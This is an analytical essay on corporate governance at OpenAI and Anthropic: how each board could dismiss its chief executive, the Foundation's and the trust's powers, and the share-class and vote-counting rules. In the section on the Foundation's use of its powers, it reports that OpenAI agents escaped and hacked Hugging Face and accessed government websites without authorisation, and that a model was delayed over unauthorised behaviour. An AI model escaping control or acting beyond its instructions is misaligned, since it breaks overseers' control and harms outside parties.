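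The old directors did win some concessions. Altman had wanted everyone who voted against him to leave, but D'Angelo stayed. Altman and Brockman did not get their seats back, so for a time no OpenAI executive sat on the board. Altman also agreed to an investigation of his conduct, which the new directors would oversee. Smith warned him that his future "would be decided by Larry", whom he considered too "mercurial". Altman told the Microsoft executives that it was "bullshit" but that he would accept Summers because he wanted to "save this".

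These concessions ended in March 2024, when the investigation concluded with the new board's full support for Altman and he regained his board seat. Sue Desmond-Hellmann, a former head of the Gates Foundation whom Nadella had suggested in the texts, joined the board at the same time. Rosie Campbell, who worked on AI safety at OpenAI, testified that she had worried the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" as those who left. When Musk's lawyer asked Nadella why he had proposed mostly business leaders, Nadella said he had not thought safety was the problem and had wanted a board mature enough to ensure that OpenAI "doesn't blow up".

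### Bad execution or a weak position?

One explanation for Altman's return is that the directors carried out a defensible decision badly. They kept it so secret that nobody outside the board was ready to support it, and they had no successor who wanted the job. They had a 52-page memo of allegations but published only a sentence or two. Nadella, whose company could do most to help or hurt the board, testified that he never got a specific explanation even in private. He called the affair "amateur city" and suspected jealousy, and the board had told him nothing that might have changed his mind.

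Toner put much of the blame on Murati. She testified that Murati would not serve as interim chief executive unless the board could "legitimize" the decision, and did not seem to understand that she could have legitimised it herself by telling her team about her own complaints. Toner said that Murati had been checking the wind's direction and "didn't realize that she was the wind". The criticism has some merit, since Murati's word would have carried weight with employees who had never met Toner. Reuters reported Sutskever's testimony that he and Murati had discussed removing Altman "for a long time", yet she seemed to switch her support to Altman almost as soon as he was removed. The board gave her only an evening's notice, which was too little time to learn whether she would defend the decision in public.

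Other witnesses at the trial blamed bad legal advice. Atkins (2026) reported in *OpenAI Ouster About Governance, Not Bad Counsel, Pros Say* that experts thought poor governance was the more likely cause. "Poor governance" could mean either that the directors governed badly or that they worked within a bad system, and these problems need different fixes.

On the second explanation, a more competent board would probably have lost too. The directors had the legal authority, but however carefully they prepared, employees could leave, investors could withdraw from the share sale, and Microsoft controlled the computing power and most of the money. Altman made a similar point on a podcast in 2024. He said that although the board had the legal ability to fire him, "in practice it didn't quite work", and he called this "its own kind of governance failure". *Altman Testifies in OpenAI Trial, Fires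 Back at Accusations of Cofounder Musk* (Luciano-Adams, 2026) reports that Molo played the clip to the jury in May 2026.

OpenAI's lawyer William Savitt then had Altman clarify that the old board had technically fired him, rehired him and appointed its own replacements. The directors were therefore formally in control throughout, but they voted to rehire him while nearly every employee was threatening to leave, so the vote is poor evidence of control. Altman's admission that the board could not really dismiss him is stronger evidence, because it was against his interest. It doesn't explain why the dismissal failed, though, and the dismissal would also have failed if the board had handled it clumsily.

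The timing fits both explanations. By Friday night, employees were already promising to resign, before Microsoft had offered anyone a job and before Shear had arrived. This suggests that Altman's support did not depend on the directors' later mistakes. But the directors had also just publicly accused a popular leader of dishonesty without giving an example, and some of the employees' anger was surely about that.

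The board's secrecy is also difficult to judge. If Sutskever was right that Altman would have stopped the discussions, consulting Microsoft or senior staff in advance could have ended the attempt to remove him before any vote. The directors may have had to act without allies or not at all, in which case their weak position partly caused the poor execution.

OpenAI's structure probably made it possible for Altman to return, and the board's handling of the dismissal probably sped up his return. If the directors had published good evidence on Friday and had a respected successor ready, some employees would probably have waited, and Microsoft might have found it embarrassing to hire Altman. Companies do dismiss popular chief executives for proven fraud without losing the whole staff. But the share sale would still have been in danger, and Nadella would still have feared losing the researchers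 to a competitor.

Evidence would matter even more if a board dismissed a leader for believing that AI should succeed humanity. Few employees would sign a letter supporting someone they had heard say that AI ought to replace them and their children. But if the directors had only a series of suspicious decisions, each with a plausible business reason, they would be asking employees to give up a great deal of money on trust. OpenAI's directors could not persuade employees to do that even with several first-hand examples of dishonesty.

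## Could OpenAI's board remove its chief executive today?

OpenAI's directors could still lawfully dismiss Sam Altman, but they would probably need more votes than in 2023 and might have to hold votes on two boards. In 2023, one nonprofit board oversaw the whole organization and dismissed him directly. Since October 28, 2025, that nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, has appointed the directors of the commercial company, OpenAI Group PBC, and those directors choose the chief executive.

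OpenAI's December 2024 plan would have made the nonprofit a separate charity with no more say over the company than any other minority stockholder. The attorneys general of California and Delaware pressed OpenAI to reconsider. In a May 2025 letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI (2025) wrote that the nonprofit's board had decided to keep control. As Axios' *Where OpenAI's for-profit switcheroo leaves Sam Altman* (2025) pointed out, this meant that the board could in theory fire Altman again, as it had in November 2023.

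### The Foundation's stake

The Foundation appoints directors through Class N stock, which only it holds. It also owns ordinary shares. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, these made up 26% of the company when the restructuring closed and were worth about $130 billion. Microsoft held roughly 27%, and employees and other investors held the rest.

Lower figures for 2026 put the Foundation's stake at 22.5% and Microsoft's at 23.3%. Both stakes shrank by about the same proportion, which suggests that OpenAI issued new shares to others and that neither holder sold. OpenAI is also much more valuable now, and at its $852 billion valuation a 22.5% stake would be worth about $192 billion.

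The size of the Foundation's stake affects who can remove directors, though not who appoints them. Not For Private Gain's *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), by a former OpenAI employee and several legal advocates, cites a charter provision that lets stockholders remove directors by a two-thirds vote. They can remove at most a third of the board in any twelve months, and only the Foundation can fill the empty seats. If each ordinary share carries one vote, removing a director without the Foundation's support would have required holders of about 90% of the other shares to agree when the Foundation owned 26%. At 22.5%, the figure is about 86%. Such a vote would still be very hard to organise, though a few large investors might threaten one to put pressure on a director.

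### How a removal would work

In June 2026 the Foundation's eight directors were Altman, chairman Bret Taylor, Adam D'Angelo, Sue Desmond-Hellmann, the retired general Paul Nakasone, the investor Adebayo Ogunlesi, the lawyer Nicole Seligman and the computer scientist Zico Kolter. All but Kolter also sat on the PBC's board. In July the Foundation announced that the heads of two financial companies, David Vélez of Nubank and Robin Vince of BNY, were joining both boards. In September the safety researcher Paul Christiano joined only the Foundation's board.

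If nobody has left since, the Foundation has eleven directors and the PBC has nine, and all nine also sit on the Foundation's board. All of the PBC's directors except Altman are outsiders. Of those eight, only D'Angelo was on the board before Altman became chief executive, and only he voted to dismiss Altman in 2023.

A simple majority of the PBC's directors may not be enough to dismiss the chief executive. Bylaws adopted in October 2025 require two-thirds of the directors who are not employees, according to *OpenAI changed its bylaws in 2025* (2026) by Shopifreaks, an e-commerce newsletter that summarised documents from David Schizer, Musk's expert witness. This account is second-hand, and the bylaws' exact wording affects how many votes are needed. Schizer reportedly calculated that Altman needed only two other directors to keep his job when the PBC had six outside directors. But the other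 four would have been exactly two-thirds of the six, enough to remove him under the reported rule. Schizer's figure is right only if the bylaws require more than two-thirds or count Altman's own vote.

The two appointments in July made this uncertainty matter less. With eight outside directors, dismissing Altman takes six votes on any of these readings, so three supporters can block it. Under a simple majority of all nine directors, five votes would be enough, and he would need four supporters. The rule therefore makes dismissal somewhat harder but not impossible. It would not have saved him in 2023, when all three outside directors voted against him.

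A removal could go through up to four steps:

1. The PBC's outside directors vote. If six of the eight agree, Altman is dismissed. Kolter and Christiano can attend as observers but have no vote.
2. If that vote fails, the Foundation's board can vote on replacing some of the PBC's directors. Kolter and Christiano do have votes here. Altman might have to stay out because of his obvious conflict of interest. Assuming that a simple majority is enough and everyone else attends, six votes are needed whether or not he takes part.
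3. The Foundation removes enough of Altman's supporters from the PBC's board, and appoints replacements if it wants to.
4. The PBC's outside directors vote again.

Suppose four of the eight outside directors want to remove Altman. They are two votes short on the PBC's board, but with Kolter and Christiano they have six of the eleven votes on the Foundation's board. Those six could remove the four directors who supported Altman, and the remaining four could then dismiss him unanimously. Kolter and Christiano can't remove anybody by themselves, but their votes reduce the number of shared directors needed from six to four.

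In practice, the four directors would have to remove four colleagues from a board shortly after losing a vote to them. The overlap matters most here, because a parent organisation is useful when its directors can take a fresh look at a subsidiary's decision, and nine of the Foundation's eleven directors would be reviewing a decision they had just made. Not For Private Gain warns that if the shared directors are loyal mainly to the PBC, the Foundation's power over the PBC's board would be "effectively meaningless". That power would mainly protect those directors from large stockholders such as Microsoft.

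The overlap could also make removal easier. If most of the outside directors had lost confidence in Altman, they could hold both votes in an afternoon without having to persuade a second group who knew less about the company.

### What the attorneys general's conditions add

Most of the two states' conditions appear in a memorandum that OpenAI signed with the California Attorney General (2025). The conditions affect who the directors are, what they may consider and whether OpenAI can quietly weaken the Foundation's powers. None of them directly changes the number of votes needed to dismiss a chief executive.

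The most useful condition requires OpenAI's directors to consider only the mission on safety and security issues, rather than balancing it against other interests as PBC directors usually must. If dismissing a dangerous leader would cost investors $200 billion, the directors would have to ignore the loss.

However, this applies only if the dismissal counts as a safety issue. The company's charter does not define "safety and security decisions", according to Bracy's *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status* (2026). If directors dismissed a chief executive today over a breakdown in trust, the reason WilmerHale gave for the 2023 dismissal, they might have to apply the ordinary balancing rule. A succession view should be easier to treat as a safety issue, because a leader who would accept AI replacing people has less reason to keep AI under human control.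 But the directors would have to make that argument themselves, and any who wanted to keep the leader could call the dismissal a personnel matter.

Another condition requires a majority of the PBC's directors to be independent, meaning they can't be employees or managers or have any relationship that could compromise their judgment. The PBC's board itself decides who meets this test, and Not For Private Gain objected that OpenAI already counted some directors as independent despite their ties to it through other organisations. The test also doesn't cover beliefs, so a director with no financial ties to OpenAI could still agree with a leader who thought AI should inherit the world.

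Directors who sit on both boards must take annual training on the different duties they owe to each. The PBC's chief compliance officer, who works for the company that Altman runs, provides the training with outside lawyers.

The notice requirements protect the Foundation's power to replace directors. The Foundation must give California 21 days' written notice before it agrees to a change of control, a change to the PBC's mission or a charter amendment that would end its sole right to appoint directors. Delaware also gets advance notice of significant changes in governance, according to the Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025). The notice period gives California three weeks to decide whether to go to court, but no veto. Under the memorandum, the Foundation's directors decide whether to ever give up the Class N stock.

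California's notice requirement does not cover the dismissal of a chief executive, so the directors could still act as secretly as they did in 2023. Leaving dismissals out is probably sensible, since three weeks' warning would give a leader time to organise employees and investors.

The attorneys general may also be able to pressure directors who do nothing. *Not For Private Gain* argues that the attorneys general could intervene if the Foundation failed to remove PBC directors who were undermining the mission. Members of one of the Foundation's committees must be available to meet California's officials twice a year, and senior PBC staff every quarter. A worried director could use one of those meetings to raise concerns about the chief executive, although the memorandum doesn't require this.

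### The power to stop a model

The Foundation can also intervene without dismissing anybody. Its Safety and Security Committee can require OpenAI to make a model safer or halt its release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

The chief executive usually decides whether to release a model. Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks from its models, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the model and recommends safeguards. Altman or someone he designates then decides whether it is safe enough to release (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The committee may be able to overrule that decision, but it must first know of a reason to.

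It is unclear how often OpenAI needs the committee's consent. Jordan News' *OpenAI Appoints AI Safety Researcher Paul Christiano to Its Board* says the committee has final authority over releases. California's memorandum provides for a contract that gives the committee "an effective approval right" over the PBC's actions on safety and security, which might mean that some releases need its consent. OpenAI has to show the contract to the attorney general but not to the public. OpenAI also hadn't published a September 2024 document setting out the committee's authority when Not For Private Gain asked for its release in November 2025.

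The committee could use this power to hold back a model while directors investigated the chief executive. Its authority also covers how OpenAI develops models, so it could perhaps stop a leader from giving an AI system dangerous powers inside the company, if it found out in time.

Kolter chairs the committee and cannot sit on the PBC's board. He may observe all meetings of that board and its committees, and he must receive the information its directors regularly get, plus anything else they are given about safety. He therefore has about the same information as the directors, so if management misled them about a safety review, it would probably mislead him too.

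Christiano is an unusual choice because he has publicly said that the industry, including OpenAI, is not on course to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. He led OpenAI's research on alignment (making AI systems act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021, then founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit. He also advises the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, where he will recuse himself from matters involving OpenAI and from all model evaluations, according to the OpenAI Foundation. The recusal does not apply to his role on the committee.

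Christiano and Kolter may not be able to halt a release by themselves. When OpenAI put Kolter in charge of the committee in September 2024, its other members were D'Angelo, Nakasone and Seligman, all directors of the PBC. If all three are still members, they could outvote Kolter and Christiano.

*Not For Private Gain* doubts that part-time directors can oversee thousands of employees without full-time staff of their own. But the Foundation has a right to use the PBC's research, models and employees free of charge for its mission, and its board decides what it reasonably needs if the two organisations disagree. It could therefore borrow engineers to check whether a model had passed its reviews, though their careers would still depend on Altman's company.

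### The case for and against shared directors

OpenAI says most directors sit on both boards "to avoid fragmented governance" and to keep the mission and commercial success together. This is a reasonable concern. A Foundation board made up entirely of outsiders would know less about the company, and a lack of information was one of the old board's main problems. Two boards with different members could also spend months arguing over a decision that OpenAI needed to make in a week.

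OpenAI also argues in *Built to benefit everyone* that its success makes the Foundation's stake more valuable and so pays for more charitable work, beginning with a $25 billion commitment to health and to making society more resilient to AI.

But the same stake gives the Foundation a strong reason to keep a successful chief executive. If dismissing Altman halved OpenAI's valuation, the Foundation would lose about $96 billion, nearly four times its initial charitable commitment. It also holds a warrant that entitles it to additional shares if OpenAI's share price is more than ten times higher after 15 years. *Not For Private Gain* raises the concern that this could make the Foundation favour speed when caution would be better for the public.

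Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that with so many shared directors "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". She still considers the final settlement better than the earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mostly handing out grants. She also complains that companies don't have to publish much about how they are governed, so outsiders can hardly tell whether a board is doing its job.

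Robert Weissman of the consumer advocacy group Public Citizen called the nonprofit's control "illusory" because, he said, there was no evidence that it had ever imposed its values on the business (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). The 2023 dismissal of the chief executive is a counterexample, since the directors at least tried. But most of those directors are gone, and their replacements have shown no sign of wanting to try again. In April 2026, Bloomberg columnist Olson (2026) wrote in *OpenAI Has the Person to Curb Its Wild Spending* that there was "little chance of another dramatic termination" by a board that was pressing the company to deliver returns for investors.

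### Has the Foundation used its powers?

There is no known public record of the Foundation removing a PBC director, or of the Safety and Security Committee overruling Altman on a release. The most likely occasion for either came after July 2026, when OpenAI's escaped agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI later disclosed other cases in which agents exceeded their instructions, including by accessing government websites without authorisation.

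OpenAI did respond to the later cases. In September it paused training of its most advanced models until it was confident that it had additional safeguards. On September 28 it also held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI had to weigh that against the risk of unauthorised behaviour. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) describes both decisions without mentioning the committee. CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* likewise reports the delay as OpenAI's own choice.

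The committee may have privately insisted on the delay, or it may not have needed to. Altman was publicly calling for the industry to slow down at the time, and there is no sign that he resisted. The episode is good evidence that OpenAI can hold back a model when its management agrees, but almost none about what would happen if the committee wanted to stop a release and the chief executive did not.

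The lack of a record might also mean only that nobody has published one. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*, concluded from a set of dismissals at OpenAI that AI companies alone currently decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. California's attorney general may know more. His office has confirmed that it is investigating OpenAI, according to Bracy, who belongs to a coalition of groups critical of the restructuring, but the investigation's findings are not public.

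### What a stock market listing would change

OpenAI filed the first paperwork for a stock market listing in June 2026, and in September Altman said the listing would not happen until 2027. New stockholders would not choose the directors, because the Foundation would keep its Class N stock, which would let it appoint the whole board even if it sold all of its ordinary shares.

Bracy presents this as a risk investors should know about, because a charity with no financial stake could make decisions that lower the share price. It might also help the mission, because a Foundation that had sold its shares would lose no money by dismissing a chief executive popular with investors. But its directors would still face the same pressures if most of them also sat on the PBC's board.

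If the Foundation sold the shares, it would lose the votes it can use to protect PBC directors from removal by other stockholders. Issuing new shares in the listing would also weaken this protection. But a two-thirds majority is harder to assemble from many thousands of public stockholders than from a few large funds.

A listing would probably help outsiders most by making OpenAI disclose more. Companies normally file their charters and bylaws with a prospectus, so a listing would settle whether dismissing Altman takes a vote of two-thirds of the outside directors. Bracy's coalition has asked the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American stock markets, to make OpenAI fully disclose its governance risks before it lists. But Bracy notes that the SEC has proposed requiring less disclosure from companies with higher valuations, and OpenAI could be worth as much as $1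 trillion when it lists.

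## Could Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust remove the company's leaders?

The Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot dismiss Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, but it elects four of the company's seven directors, and those four could dismiss him if they all agreed. One of the four seats was empty in late October 2026, so the other three directors would have needed either the vote of a director the trust had not chosen or a meeting in which Amodei took no part.

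Anthropic's shares began trading on the Nasdaq on November 19, 2026, valuing the company at roughly $1.5 trillion, according to *Anthropic goes public* (Vonk, 2026). Anthropic sold 1.127 billion shares at $83 each in the offering, which closed the next day (Anthropic, 2026). Buyers got one vote per share but almost no influence, because Anthropic had already divided control between the trust and its seven co-founders.

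### How the trust came to have four seats

The trust has elected directors through its Class T stock since 2023. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* explains that the company wanted its directors to properly balance profit and the public good when a decision's consequences would reach far beyond the company. Its lawyers, Morley and colleagues, wrote that the trustees must use their powers to ensure Anthropic combines profit with its mission. The trustees therefore can't ignore profit altogether, whereas OpenAI's directors must do so on safety issues.

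The trust's power was to grow with time and with the money Anthropic raised. One trigger, according to *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a post by a critic who obtained the charter from Delaware, was a finding by the directors that the company had raised $6 billion. Anthropic had raised $13.7 billion by November 2024, but the trust took until 2026 to fill all its board seats. It chose the software executive Jay Kreps in 2024, Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings in May 2025 and Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, on April 14, 2026. Chris Liddell, a former finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors who also worked in Donald Trump's first White House, joined in February 2026. Anthropic did not say who had appointed him, but *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) concludes by elimination that the trust did.

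Kreps resigned on May 22, so the trust's directors had filled all four seats for less than six weeks. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document it filed to go public, describes the Class T directors as a majority of the board's "authorized members", which includes empty seats. After Kreps left, the trust had chosen three of the six people on the board.

### The trustees

The trust also had one of its five seats vacant in October. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, named the four trustees. Neil "Buddy" Shah, the chair, runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative and used to help manage GiveWell, which evaluates charities. Richard Fontaine, a trustee since June 2025, runs a national security think tank. On July 9, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the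 Federal Reserve. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reported that the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs joined in October.

According to Anthropic (2026), the trust also appointed Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court, in January, but he was no longer a trustee in October. Of the five people who started in 2023, only Shah remains. One of the others, Paul Christiano, left in 2024 for a government job and now sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board.

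The trustees own no Anthropic stock, so they would not lose money if they supported a dismissal that halved the share price. The OpenAI Foundation would lose money in the same situation because it owns shares in OpenAI. However, the ban on owning stock does not cover the directors whom Anthropic's trustees elect, who may receive part of their pay in shares.

Because terms last one year, trustees can decline to renew a colleague who keeps asking awkward questions about the chief executive as easily as one who has stopped paying attention. The chief executive also has some influence over who joins the trust, since the trustees consult him before choosing anyone new.

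### Five classes of stock

Anthropic's founders gained a great deal of formal power when the company listed. In September, The Information's *Anthropic Seeks Palantir-Style Voting Control for Seven Co-Founders Ahead of IPO* reported that the company was asking stockholders to give the co-founders voting control over most corporate matters. The resulting structure has five classes of stock:

| Class | Who holds it | What it can vote on |
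|---|---|---|
| A | Public stockholders, the co-founders and others | General matters, with 49.9% of the vote in total |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | A few limited matters |
| F | The co-founders' company | General matters, with 50.1% of the vote |
| N | Mainly business partners, including Amazon and Google | Nothing, unless the law requires a vote |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | The election and removal of four directors |

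Class F and Class T each have one share, and neither share gives its holder a right to Anthropic's profits. Issuing more Class A stock doesn't reduce the founder share's 50.1%.

The founder share dominates the election of the three directors not chosen by the trust. They are Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and board chair; and Yasmin Razavi, a partner at the investment firm Spark Capital. Before the listing, common stockholders elected the two Amodeis and investors with preferred stock elected Razavi. The trust kept its four seats, but the founders gained control of the investors' seat. Of the three directors, the investors' representative might have been the most likely to vote against a chief executive who was damaging the company. Razavi could still do that, but the founders could then replace her.

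According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the founder share belongs to a company whose members are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. Any four of the seven can decide how it votes, so Dario Amodei does not control it alone. If no four agree, its votes are split in the same proportions as the Class A stockholders' votes, which would give public investors the decision. If the co-founders disagreed about whether to remove Amodei, they could therefore lose control of all three seats.

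The founders can't use their share to remove Class T directors. If four Class T directors dismissed Amodei, the founders could still keep him on the board as an ordinary director.

### The employee vote

The trust is not completely free to choose all four directors. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), a Chinese summary of TechCrunch reporting, one of the four is a "designated" director. When the trust appoints that director, or removes them without cause, the board's nominating committee can refuse to approve the decision and refer it to a vote of Anthropic's employees. Class E stock, which gives employees votes on limited matters and no share of the profits, seems to exist for votes of this kind.

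Daniela Amodei, the chief executive's sister, sits on Anthropic's nominating committee. Nasdaq normally requires companies to leave nominations to independent directors, but it exempts "controlled" companies, in which one holder elects most of the board. *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report carried by KSL, notes that Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board and is using the exemption to put her on the committee. The trust's power has thus allowed her to help decide when to challenge the trust's choices, although the other members might outvote her.

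The designated seat matters because it could give the founders' side a majority. Their three directors are one vote short. If the designated director supported the chief executive and the employees refused to let the trust remove that director, the chief executive would have four votes out of seven. This is presumably what Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, meant by his conclusion that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust. (He is the blogger thezvi.)

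As described, the rule lets employees reject the trust's choice of director but not make their own, so they could leave the seat empty but not give it to a friend of the chief executive. The rule also doesn't apply to removal for cause. If the designated director had lied to the trustees, for example, they could probably act without the employees. But voting to keep the chief executive would not be misconduct, so removing a director for that vote would be without cause.

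There is a sensible argument for consulting employees. OpenAI's directors learned in 2023 that a dismissal can fail if almost all employees threaten to resign, and a formal vote would at least show the trustees how much support they had before they went further. Employees might also defend the mission against trustees who had misunderstood it. But Anthropic chose trustees with no financial stake in the company, and it gave some of their power to employees, who may have most of their wealth in it. Most employees own stock and report, directly or indirectly, to the chief executive.

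### Counting the votes

Suppose the trust's directors want to dismiss Dario Amodei, and both Daniela Amodei and Razavi want to keep him. Suppose also that a simple majority of the directors at the meeting can dismiss a chief executive, which is Delaware's default rule. The first number in each cell is the votes for dismissal:

| | Everyone votes | Dario Amodei stays out | Both Amodeis stay out |
|---|---|---|---|
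| Full board, the trust's four directors agree | 4–3, dismissed | 4–2, dismissed | 4–1, dismissed |
| One trust seat empty, the other three agree | 3–3, stays | 3–2, dismissed | 3–1, dismissed |
| Full board, one trust director dissents | 3–4, stays | 3–3, stays | 3–2, dismissed |
| One trust seat empty, one trust director dissents | 2–4, stays | 2–3, stays | 2–2, stays |

When the board is full, the trust's four directors can dismiss Anthropic's leader even if he and every other director vote against it. In this respect, Anthropic's board could dismiss its leader more easily than OpenAI's could, since dismissing Altman would take six of the eight outside directors.

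With a seat empty, the result depends on whether Amodei votes on his own job. He has a conflict of interest, so a well-advised board would ask him to recuse himself. But Delaware law does not automatically stop him from voting. If he insisted, the directors might have to ask a court whether his vote counted, and he would remain chief executive until it ruled.

The empty seat also makes it harder to hold a meeting, because vacant seats normally still count when the quorum is calculated. Anthropic would need four directors present, so the trust's three could not meet alone, and the other three could prevent a vote by staying away. Directors who did that to protect a colleague might be breaching their duties, but proving it would take time. If all four Class T seats were filled, those directors could meet without the others.

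If Anthropic's directors planned to dismiss Dario and Daniela Amodei at a special meeting, they would have to tell both of them that the meeting was coming, because all directors are entitled to notice. OpenAI's directors could act in secret in 2023. Even if the notice did not explain why the meeting was being held, the Amodeis might have a day or more to call employees and the other founders.

### Replacing a director who dissents

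Now suppose the board is full but one of the trust's four directors refuses to vote for dismissal. The trust can try to replace the dissenter:

1. The trustees vote to remove the director. If they decide by simple majority and one of their own seats is empty, three of the four must agree.
2. If the dissenter holds one of the three ordinary Class T seats, the removal takes effect. The trustees appoint somebody who has seen the evidence and is willing to act on it, and the board dismisses the chief executive by four votes to three.
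3. If the dissenter holds the designated seat, the nominating committee can refuse to approve the removal and send it to the employees. If the employees side with the director, the chief executive stays.
4. If the employees side with the trust, the seat is empty. The other three directors can try to dismiss the chief executive immediately, but they succeed only if he stays out of the vote and at least one opponent attends to make up a quorum. Otherwise the trust has to appoint a replacement, and the committee can send that appointment to the employees too.

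In the worst case, the trust would have to win two employee votes before its directors could dismiss anyone. The votes would formally be about an outside director whom most employees had never met, but everyone would know that the chief executive's job depended on the result. The chief executive could campaign for weeks while the trustees decided how much of their evidence was safe to publish.

The trustees could avoid much of this by choosing the designated director carefully. They should also fill every empty seat while relations with the founders are good. If they leave the designated seat empty until a dispute begins, the committee could send the appointment to the employees when they are most likely to see it as an attack on the chief executive.

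### The chief executive's tie-breaking vote

According to loops, Anthropic's earlier charter also let the chief executive break a tied vote if he was a director and had no conflict of interest. Anthropic adopted a new charter for its listing, and it is not clear whether that charter keeps this rule. Neither 凤凰网 nor KSL mentions it in describing the new structure.

The extra vote would make little difference to a motion to dismiss the chief executive. He would have a conflict of interest, so he could not use it. He would not need it either, because a tied motion fails and he would keep his job.

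The casting vote would matter more for other decisions. On a board split three to three, a chief executive who held it could get his proposals approved over the objections of all the trust's directors. He might change a committee's membership, for instance, or approve a plan to give an AI system more control over the company's research. While Kreps's seat was empty and the old charter applied, Amodei had that power over any tied vote in which he had no conflict of interest. There is no public evidence that he ever used it.

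### Changing or ending the trust

A leader facing dismissal might try to get rid of the trust first. Under the 2023 design, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust, and the threshold was to rise as the trust gained seats. Anthropic reasoned that it might need to correct mistakes because nobody had tried such a structure before, but that this need would shrink with experience while the stakes grew.

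凤凰网 reports that the trust now lasts until 85% of ordinary stockholders vote to end it, or until the trust decides to withdraw and the board approves. Who could reach 85% depends on whether the founder share counts. If it does, public investors, with 49.9% of the vote, can't end the trust without the founders. The founders couldn't end it alone either, because they would need another 34.9% of the total vote, or about 70% of the Class A votes.

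If only Class A votes count, anyone with just over 15% of them can block an attempt by investors to end the trust. The seven co-founders hold about 240 million Class A shares each, or roughly 1.7 billion together. That is about a tenth of all Anthropic's stock, and a larger share of the votes because Class N stock has none, so the co-founders might need only a few allies to block such an attempt. But each of them has promised to give away 80% of their stock, which would leave them with far fewer votes.

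On either reading, a chief executive could not abolish the trust quickly unless the trustees cooperated. Voluntary withdrawal may be easier. If a chief executive gradually won over the trustees and the directors they elect, the two groups could agree to end the trust without asking stockholders.

The founders can also block most decisions that require a general stockholder vote. If Anthropic's directors dismissed Amodei and wanted to merge with another company, as OpenAI's directors did in 2023, they would need the founders' approval because a Delaware merger normally requires a majority of the stockholders' votes.

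The founders' control has no fixed end date. It lapses if the founders' company has fewer than three of the seven as members for 90 days, and ifeng (凤凰网) reports that the founders may also give it up once ten years have passed since the listing. Dismissing one founder would therefore not end it, because six members would remain even if Amodei also had to leave the founders' company.

When the founder share lapses, the trust will still elect a majority of the board. KSL reports that the board will then divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. This protects the company from a hostile investor, who would need more than one annual election to replace most of the directors. It might also slow the trust, because Delaware's default rule lets stockholders remove members of such a board only for cause. The trust could replace a dissenting director mid-term only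 if Anthropic's charter made an exception.

If the trust has also ended by then, ordinary stockholders will choose all the directors. Anthropic's rules would still require those directors to follow its public benefit purpose, but no independent body would choose them for their commitment to it.

### Is the trust powerless?

Critics have doubted the trust almost since Anthropic announced it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, first published on the website AI Lab Watch, objected that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust and that Anthropic had not published the details. It argued that Anthropic had not shown the trust could do anything stockholders disliked. The complaint was fair, because the trust's power to elect directors would have meant very little if Amazon, Google and a few funds had been able to abolish the trust whenever they disliked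 its decisions.

The critic who later obtained the charter found the voting thresholds for changing the trust, but little else important. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* treated the absence of bad news as slightly reassuring but said the earlier concerns remained in some form. In October 2026, loops found no provision in the charter that let stockholders override the trust. Converting the trust's Class T stock into ordinary stock required both the trust's consent and a supermajority of stockholders. loops concluded that the way to dismantle the trust must be in the trust's own agreement, which was not public.

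The filings of late 2026 resolve most of this objection. Ending the trust requires approval from 85% of ordinary stockholders, and Amazon's and Google's Class N stock normally has no vote. Outside investors are now a minor threat to the trust, and a smaller one than the founders and employees, on whom the critics had focused less.

For three years, people outside Anthropic, including those the trust was supposed to benefit, had to take the trust's independence largely on faith. On October 22, four days before Anthropic published its registration statement, Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, still described the trust as opaque and its terms as undisclosed. The registration statement then set out who elects which directors and how the founder share works, but only because Anthropic wanted to sell shares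 to the public.

During that period, loops noticed that the earlier charter mentioned a "Voting Agreement" to which the trust seemed to be a party, and which might oblige it to appoint directors in certain ways. If such an obligation survived the listing, the trustees might have less freedom to replace a dissenting director than the vote count suggests.

Critics also point out that the first five trustees were chosen by Anthropic's board, on which the founders were influential. Anthropic answered that it had spent a year searching for suitable people and that the trustees would elect their successors. This objection is weaker now that Shah is the only one of those five left. But the founders helped pick the people who picked the present trustees, and people tend to choose successors who think as they do. If the founders shared a blind spot about one of their own, the trustees might well have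 inherited it.

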